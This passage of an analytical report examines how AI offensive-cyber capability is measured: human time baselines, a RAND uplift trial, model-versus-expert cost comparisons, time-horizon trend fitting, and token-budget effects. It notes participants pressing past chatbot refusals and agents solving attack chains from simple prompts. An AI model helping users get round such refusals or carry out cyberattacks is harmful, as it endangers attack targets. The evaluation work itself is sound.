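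Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 452* that the study had 291 tasks with records of completed attempts and time estimates that the ten professionals had "calibrated". The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the study involved testing with these experts, so at least some of the times presumably come from people doing the tasks. But ten people working the advertised hours would supply between 60 and about 300 hours in total, or at most about an hour per task, and some puzzles in these benchmarks take many hours. Unless the ten worked far more than Lyptus asked for, many of the long times must be estimates.

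This is still a much better basis than Peters had in 2025. People who do this work for a living are less likely to misjudge a long task than a software engineer with a chatbot, and they can correct for the speed of a winning team. The remaining bias is probably towards short times, because Lyptus gave people tasks that suited them. That choice is defensible, since a criminal group would also give a task to whichever member was best at it, but it means the times are those of a specialist rather than an average professional. With only ten people divided among several specialities, one fast or slow person could also set the times for a whole type of task.

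The two studies' headline figures are not directly comparable. Peters's best models completed six-minute tasks half the time, and Lyptus's best completed tasks of about 3.2 hours at the same rate. Lyptus's models were newer and had a larger allowance, and the human times had also changed, so the difference does not measure just eight or nine months of progress.

### Familiarity and pay on a live network

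Evaluators can also give people and models the same target for the same number of hours, instead of timing people on puzzles. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a large university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. (A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses.) They scored each flaw by its severity and by the technical skill needed to find and exploit it. No one had to complete a set task to be scored, so the result did not leave out failed attempts.

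The researchers recruited ten professionals through personal referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and relied on self-reported experience. The professionals' scores ranged more than fourfold, from 25.4 to 111.4, although they were chosen in the same way and worked on the same network with the same tools. Whether a model is "better than a professional" depends heavily on which professional it is compared with. One version of the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, ran on a mixture of models and scored 95.2, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Another version ran only on GPT-5 and scored 53.2, ahead of five.

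The one person who beat both versions had done significant scouting from outside the network before receiving the machine that all participants worked from, and Lin and colleagues note that this familiarity sped up the work. Without it, the best agent might have come first. Evaluators who time people on puzzles can easily miss such familiarity, because players often read published solutions and may not mention that they have seen a similar trick before.

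Two other conditions probably made the professionals look worse than they are. They worked for up to ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Each also received a flat $2,000, however much they found. Criminals, who earn nothing from a failed attack, and competition teams, who want to win, have a stronger reason to persist. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which helped both the professionals and the agents. With ten professionals, the researchers did not have enough data for meaningful statistical tests.

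### Novices with a chatbot

The comparisons so far are between a model and a person. AISI also commissioned RAND to measure the uplift AI gives non-experts. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of the participants could use AI. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally skilled on average, so a large difference in results is likely to come from the AI.

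The participants attempted three complete attack chains in eight hours. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers distinguished novices from more technical participants, some of whom had a background in security. The AI group used the leading chatbots of August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

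Access to AI made little clear difference to whether people finished the chains, and the estimated effects were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots were useless. If novices made up half the sample, each group had about 40 of them, and a gap of up to about 20 points could be due to chance. A real 18-point gain would matter a great deal to defenders, but the trial was too small to show whether there was one. The harder chains provide even less evidence about whether the chatbots helped people complete them, because almost everyone failed.

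Novices in the trial who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These averages again exclude failed attempts. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers in the AI group were on average less able than those in the control group. The comparison would then understate how much AI speeds up any one person.

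AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Refusals made the AI less helpful. Of the people with AI, half had a request refused, and a fifth needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. The trial thus measured what an ordinary user could get from a model with its safeguards on. AISI often tests models without safeguards, so a modest result in one kind of test doesn't contradict a striking result in the other.

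Results also depend on how well people use the AI. RAND's estimates weakly suggest that novices gain more than technical people, but *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests the opposite. Under contest pressure, many teams that had meant to work alongside the AI handed it whole tasks instead. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise. Experienced users wrote detailed technical prompts and did better, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failures.

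Newer software removed much of the need for good prompts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only slightly, when a process got stuck.

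RAND's estimate of what a person can do with AI was out of date almost as soon as it was published on 28 May 2026. The retest followed four weeks later. The control group's results still hold. Novices and technical people without AI mostly fail to complete the harder chains in eight hours, while an agent now completes them in less than one.

The retest does not quite show that novices can now do the same, although Sperisen and colleagues say they can. The researchers ran the agent themselves and did not repeat the trial with new participants. A novice might install the software wrongly or fail to notice that a process has stopped. But the prompts were so simple that the inference is plausible. A smaller problem is that one model saved time and money by using progress another model had left on a target, so at least one of the results is better than that model would have achieved on a fresh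 copy.

### Is an expert still cheaper?

Models can also be compared with people on cost. After Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, Rob Bowley calculated in his blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would be cheaper. He started from AISI's figure of about $80 for the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and he assumed it would also use more tokens on the later, harder steps, which gave him about $880 per attempt. Since only 3 of the 10 attempts succeeded, one success would take three or four attempts and cost $2,900 to $3,500. He assumed a human would take 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or $1,750 to $2,625.

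Bowley was right to include the cost of failed attempts, which a headline about the first success leaves out. But several of his other assumptions are doubtful. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours, not 14. His figure of $880 per attempt is also probably too high. Opus 4.6's $80 attempt and Mythos Preview's attempts had the same budget of 100 million tokens, so Mythos Preview could not have used many more. At five times the price per token, its attempts would cost about $400 each if the two models used a similar mix of cheap and expensive tokens. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which also halves the cost per success. The table shows how each change affects his result.

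| Assumptions | Mythos Preview, cost per success | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bowley's own | $2,900–3,500 | $1,750–2,625 |
| Human needs 20 hours | $2,900–3,500 | $2,500–3,750 |
| Attempt costs $400 | about $1,330 | $1,750–2,625 |
| 6 successes in 10 | about $1,470 | $1,750–2,625 |
| All three changes | about $670 | $2,500–3,750 |

Either a cheaper attempt or the higher success rate is enough to make the model cheaper than the person. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed "once, reliably", so he counted the model's failures but no human ones. If one expert in three failed after working just as long, the cost of each human success would rise by half.

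Lin and colleagues' cost comparison is easy to misread in the model's favour. They report in their summary that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professionals and that certain versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, and the $18 version beat only five. However, the $60 figure is an average American salary divided by working hours, and the researchers paid their own participants $2,000 for about ten hours, or roughly $200 an hour.

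Bowley's conclusion no longer holds at later prices, whichever of these rates one uses. Even at $60 an hour, a person would have to complete the harder Zero Energy range in 50 minutes to match the $50 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's run.

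## How is a cyber time horizon estimated, and how firm is the trend?

Once every task has a human completion time, an evaluator can reduce a model's results on the suite to one number, the time horizon, and plot it against the model's release date. METR developed the method for software tasks, and AISI and Lyptus Research have used versions of it for cyber tasks. All three report that horizons are doubling, with estimates of the doubling time ranging from about three months to almost ten.

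### From a task to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts with how long each task takes a human. METR usually calculates this as the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

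The model then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR picks a pass mark that matches human performance.

Next, the evaluator fits a curve that relates success to task length:

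p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The evaluator has t and the outcomes of the runs, and uses them to find the h and β that fit those outcomes best. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

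With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to odds of success equal to (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the task length. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the odds of success on a task of t minutes are 60/t.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
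| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. This model has those odds on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 0.5, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be less than 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

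A longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers whether the model has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, which would give its success rate a half-life. The 80% horizon would then be about 19 minutes instead of the 15 under METR's curve, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. On an eight-hour task, however, the same model would succeed 11% of the time under METR's curve and 0.4% of the time under a half-life. The choice of curve matters most at the ends of the range, where suites usually have the fewest tasks.

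In the last step, the evaluator fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, using the models that were the best available when they came out. A straight line here means that the horizon doubles at a constant interval. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR also tried a straight line without logarithms and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted the data much worse.

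Using 80% horizons instead of 50% horizons makes little difference to the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimate at 204 days for 80% horizons. If β is similar for all models, each model's 80% horizon is about the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the trend line is lower but has about the same slope.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake it for how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

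### AISI's estimates

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (These models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 5.9 in one year and 34 in two. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By September 2027, that would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster rate.

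AISI called the drop in its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 an acceleration, but the estimate could have changed for other reasons. If both estimates start in late 2024, the best models' horizon must have more than tripled in the three months between them, which is much faster growth than either estimate implies. That is possible, but the November estimate may also have included earlier years of slower growth, or AISI may have changed its tasks or settings. AISI's post on the new estimate doesn't give a starting date for the old one.

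Changing the tasks alone can shift the estimated trend considerably. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed some faulty ones and moved to new software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

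After February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trend lines. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the faster line, a model released half a year later should have had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

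The two models come from different companies, so a fluke in one company's training can't explain both results. But both horizons rely on the same six long tasks. If those tasks happen to suit recent models, both estimates are too high.

### Bands, caps and six long tasks

AISI used a method called the bootstrap to show the uncertainty around each model's horizon. It drew a new set of tasks at random from the real suite, so that some tasks appeared more than once and others not at all. It resampled the runs of each task in the same way, then fitted the horizon again, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each model. The inner band on its chart covers the middle 50% of the resulting horizons, and the outer band covers the middle 95%.

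Wide bands mean that a slightly different choice of tasks could have given a very different horizon. The bands for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend very high because the models almost never failed on the longest tasks. Failures on those tasks would show where success starts to fall. With so few, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 100 hours.

METR has the same problem, even with more long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra discussed an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, an increase that would take about 17 months at one doubling every 4.7 months.

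Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. A model that could solve only two-thirds of eight-hour cyber tasks would still have a 9% chance of solving all six in a random selection. Mythos Preview solved all six, but it could still fail on a third of similar tasks, which would put its 80% horizon below eight hours.

More runs on the same six tasks would hardly help. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model had the same outcome in all its runs of a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent, as METR's basic curve assumes. A new task therefore provides much more information than another run of a task that a model has already solved five times.

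The bands also leave out some sources of error. METR's bootstrap treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

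The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Kwa and colleagues had already explained that the doubling time should be firmer than any single horizon because all models attempt the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time stays the same. Choosing slower or faster human experts likewise changes the horizons more than the doubling time. The choice can matter a great deal, since outside contractors in one of METR's experiments took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the code.

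AISI's horizons also depend on a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, the best models solve nearly everything, and AISI can't calculate a horizon. If a model succeeds on every task, the fit improves slightly each time h gets larger, so no value of h fits best. The cap causes some failures, so the curve crosses 80% at a length AISI can estimate.

A fixed token cap is a reasonable way to compare models, but it means AISI's horizon measures the length of task a model can complete with a small budget and simple software. A larger budget would lengthen the horizon. Some failures happen because a model runs out of tokens, so a model that uses fewer tokens gets a longer horizon than an equally skilled one that uses more. The cap also stops being useful once a model solves the longest tasks within it, as Mythos Preview has. AISI could lower the cap again, but it would then learn even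 less about what attackers with ordinary budgets can do.

### Three evaluators and one method

Lyptus Research also found a faster pace in recent years, estimating a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024, according to The Decoder. Clark reported that the newest models Lyptus tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters recalled his earlier estimate of a doubling time of about five months.

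METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for software is shorter still, at about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). The table converts the main estimates into annual growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
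| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| METR, software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

AISI noted that its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months was close to METR's. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI was right to compare estimates for the same period and reliability level. But the agreement would have looked weaker if it had used METR's own figure of 2.9 months, which is for 50% horizons since the start of 2024.

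The evaluators are only partly independent of one another. They follow the same basic method, which Lyptus took directly from METR. They test many of the same models from the same few companies, so a jump in the capabilities of one company's models appears in every data set. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, a framework that AISI developed. METR's "software" suite also includes some cybersecurity tasks.

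The tasks and the human times differ, so the agreement is good evidence that rapid doubling is not an accident of one suite. AISI's and Lyptus's horizons are also roughly consistent. Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 would mean an 80% horizon of about 30 to 50 minutes, if the gap between the two horizons is the same as in software. AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 would have grown to about half an hour by the time Opus 4.6 came out four months later. This check is crude but still useful, because Lyptus's estimate could easily have differed from AISI's by a factor of ten.

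Cyber and software horizons have grown at roughly the same pace, but their measured levels differ more. METR's software estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, almost four times Lyptus's cyber estimate, and even the bottom of METR's interval is above Lyptus's figure. Different experts and budgets could explain some of the gap, so it does not prove that models are worse at cyber tasks.

Agreement among evaluators provides little protection against an error they all share. The most worrying shared error would be in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, if it grows with task length. Suppose the listed times are right for 15-minute tasks, but tasks listed at eight hours really take 16. If the measured horizon rises from 15 minutes to eight hours, it appears to have doubled five times but has really doubled six times, so a measured doubling time of 4.7 months should be 3.9 months.

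If evaluators give their hardest tasks to their strongest experts, who finish them faster than others would, progress would be faster than the trend line shows. ErnestScribbler identified this way of assigning tasks as the one source of bias that could change METR's doubling time and that outsiders couldn't test with the published data. Evaluators also rely on estimated times for many long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates for the rest were too high, progress has been slower than it looks.

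### Does length measure difficulty?

Critics often object that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, and AISI concedes this about its own tasks. Ord gives the example of simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but models do poorly.

A time horizon requires only that the time a task takes humans predict models' success on average, and on METR's tasks it does. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and also judged human time a strong predictor of it overall.

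But they found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in a time-horizon chart may come from models passing quickly through a range like this one.

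AISI has not shown whether its cyber suite has such a stretch. If it does, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would fall in the middle of it. AISI also cannot assume that task length predicts success as well for cyber tasks as for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite work in which length predicted success less well, including METR's own attempt to apply the method to video-understanding tasks.

There is some reason to doubt the top of AISI's range. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks in April, but none of its attempts at the six longest tasks in May's results. The May results used a newer version of the model, which may fully explain the difference. The longest tasks in the suite may also not be the hardest ones for a model. AISI could settle this by publishing the success rate for each task alongside its human time.

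Another method estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results, as item response theory does, and then converts difficulty into human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses this method to predict how long people would need for tasks, without running a new human study for each benchmark. This costs less and handles short but hard tasks better. But the conversion still has to be based on tasks that people have done, so it can't show how long a person would need for much harder tasks.

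Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, their plot was almost identical to METR's chart. So the steady rise probably reflects real improvement by the models on these tasks, though the conversion to hours is less well supported.

Real tasks are also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. A cyberattack on a defended network is messier than any task in that study, so the result is only limited evidence that the trend's pace holds for such attacks.

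### Few models, and a choice of starting date

The trends are fitted to few models, which could make them fragile. METR's updated trend included 11 models that set a record when they came out, and AISI says its own fit relies on only a small number. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to annual growth of about 5.3 to 7.6 times.

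This check is good evidence that no single unusual model determines the slope, but it doesn't address errors that affect several models at once. If the last three models before Mythos Preview all benefited from the same lucky choice of long tasks, leaving out one would change little because the other two would still pull the line up. AISI could also have left out pairs of models, or some of the tasks, and reported how much the doubling time changed.

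Fitting only record-setting models may also make the trend line slightly steeper. Models whose horizons are overestimated by chance are more likely to count as records, and so to be included in the fit, than models whose horizons are underestimated. This raises the line, probably most for the newest models, because their errors are largest. The effect is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 months and 4.7 months.

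The starting date makes a bigger difference. With METR's data, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Even estimates for similar periods differ. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024. A few months later, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024, 135 for 2025 and 210 for the longer history.

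A horizon has to double three times to go from one hour to eight. That takes about 9 months at METR's fastest rate in the table, 14 months at AISI's 4.7 months per doubling, and 29 months at Lyptus's slowest rate. A government that wants to know whether it has one year or two to prepare gets different answers depending on which of these equally careful fits it uses.

AISI can justify its starting date by the introduction of reasoning models, which were a real change in how companies built their systems. An analyst who instead starts the fit where the chart appears to bend will tend to find acceleration even in random noise. But a recent start also leaves fewer models to fit, which makes the slope less certain.

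The horizon has grown fast whichever starting date is chosen. Even at Lyptus's slowest estimate, it more than doubles each year. The evidence that growth is accelerating is weaker but still fairly good. Lyptus and METR both get shorter doubling times for later periods, and the newest models in AISI's and Lyptus's studies were above the trend lines fitted to earlier models. None of the estimates is precise enough for the difference between doubling times of 4.2 and 4.7 months, or even 4.7 and 5.7 months, to be meaningful.

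### Beyond the longest task

AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so any horizon above that is extrapolated. Estimates become unreliable even below the length of the longest task. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its January 2026 suite, whose longest tasks take about 30 hours. The same ratio would put AISI's limit at about six and a half hours. AISI also has fewer long tasks than METR, six compared with 31.

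An evaluator can delay the need for longer tasks a little by reporting the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so it reaches the length of the suite's longest tasks later, by 9 to 12 months at the growth rate AISI estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian note that longer tasks may not follow the same line as current ones. Difficulty might rise more slowly beyond 30 hours, for instance if a 100-hour task is mostly a series of 5-hour ones. METR tries to exclude such tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. Difficulty might also rise more quickly, if long tasks require a model to keep track of far more than it can.

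Extending the line into the future is a different kind of extrapolation, and AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. So far, forecasts based on METR's long-run trend have been too low. Cotra calculated that the trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised her own guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but the trend extrapolation, made almost a year ahead, was off by less than a factor of two.

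Early in 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year* argued that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. This is plausible because companies can expand a small budget item much faster than a large one. Growth had not slowed by November, as METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is still equivalent to a tenfold increase each year.

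The trend could also continue on tests while models improve more slowly at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability instead of using horizons that METR measured. Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete, which can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The data also come from software and research, not cyber. But if cyber had the same 33-fold gap, it would equal five doublings, or about two years of progress at AISI's rate. A horizon of several hours on self-contained tasks would then correspond to only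 minutes of comparable work in a real attack.

Keeping up with the trend will become increasingly expensive for evaluators. The longest task in AISI's suite would have to take about 70 hours after one year and over 400 after two. Timing five successful human attempts at a single 70-hour task would cost about $35,000 to $67,000 at skilled workers' rates, roughly the total cost of doing the same for all six of AISI's current long tasks.

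## How do the compute budget, the setup and the number of attempts change the score?

The 16-minute time horizon that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds only for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. A score also depends on which version of the model the evaluator tested and how many attempts the model got. Changing the setup can shift the score as much as a year of progress in the models.

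### What more tokens buy

Until late 2025 evaluators had little reason to pay for long runs, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks. Its partner, Irregular, gave them up to 1,000 turns, or steps of the scaffold's loop, on its own tasks. No model can fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to make room for more.

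Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but models from November 2025 gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains required ever larger increases in tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

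*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks. The cyber part covered 71 CTF tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. Models had five attempts at each task, and the software reported whether they had succeeded, so they could continue after a wrong answer. On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap. However, the threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's example of a rise from 5% to 30% is about 18 points per tenfold increase.

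On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving as the token budget increased. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI's earlier paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that none of the seven models it tested levelled off, and that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%.

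Extra tokens help little on some benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain beyond 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. CTF tasks are well suited to this kind of checking.

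Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why a suite's average score rises smoothly as the token budget grows. A given model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task. Its chance of solving that task stays near zero until the budget approaches that number, then climbs quickly. Different tasks need different amounts, so the average over many tasks rises steadily. Because each task has such a threshold, many short attempts can't replace a long one. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 5 million each would not have been enough.

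Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token use with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The examples fit better if this means that human time rises as a power of tokens, because the reverse would mean that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. If human time does rise this way, 20 times as many tokens would bring tasks about 8 to 20 times as long within reach.

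### The same models, with longer horizons

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and AISI's cap on its narrow suite is one-fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. In July, AISI recalculated its 80% time horizons at a larger budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase would otherwise take about 13 months of progress.

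The budget also changes the apparent pace of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. This is probably because newer models make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the CTF tasks in at least two of five attempts, and that they solved those tasks more reliably and with fewer tokens. But AISI says newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

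The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI had in May, when it could not calculate horizons without the cap. In July it used a "penalised" fit, which keeps an estimate away from extreme values when the data can't determine it, so the 14 hours may partly reflect the penalty. The 2-hour figure is also odd, because Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. Failures on shorter tasks must be pulling the fitted curve down.

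The Decoder reported that the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Lyptus estimates that horizons double every 5.7 months, so this gain equals about ten months of progress.

Part of the increase may have nothing to do with tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. This saves money, but it gives the model a second try at every failure while keeping all its successes. If attempts were independent and success fell with task length as in METR's formula, with β equal to 1, a second try at each failed task would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours with no increase in the budget. The real effect was probably much smaller, because models usually get the same result each time they attempt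 a task. Lyptus could measure the effect by also rerunning the failures at 2 million tokens. The summary lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation too.

The rerun shows that the model's measured horizon was too short. The Lyptus researchers also took it as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress, but a rerun of one model can't show that, because the rate changes only if newer models gain more from the larger budget than older ones. AISI's results suggest that newer models do gain more.

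### Which budget should an evaluator choose?

In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) says that the raw score is good enough if it hardly changes with spending, but that evaluators need a measure that accounts for spending if the score rises a lot. Cyber tasks clearly need such a measure.

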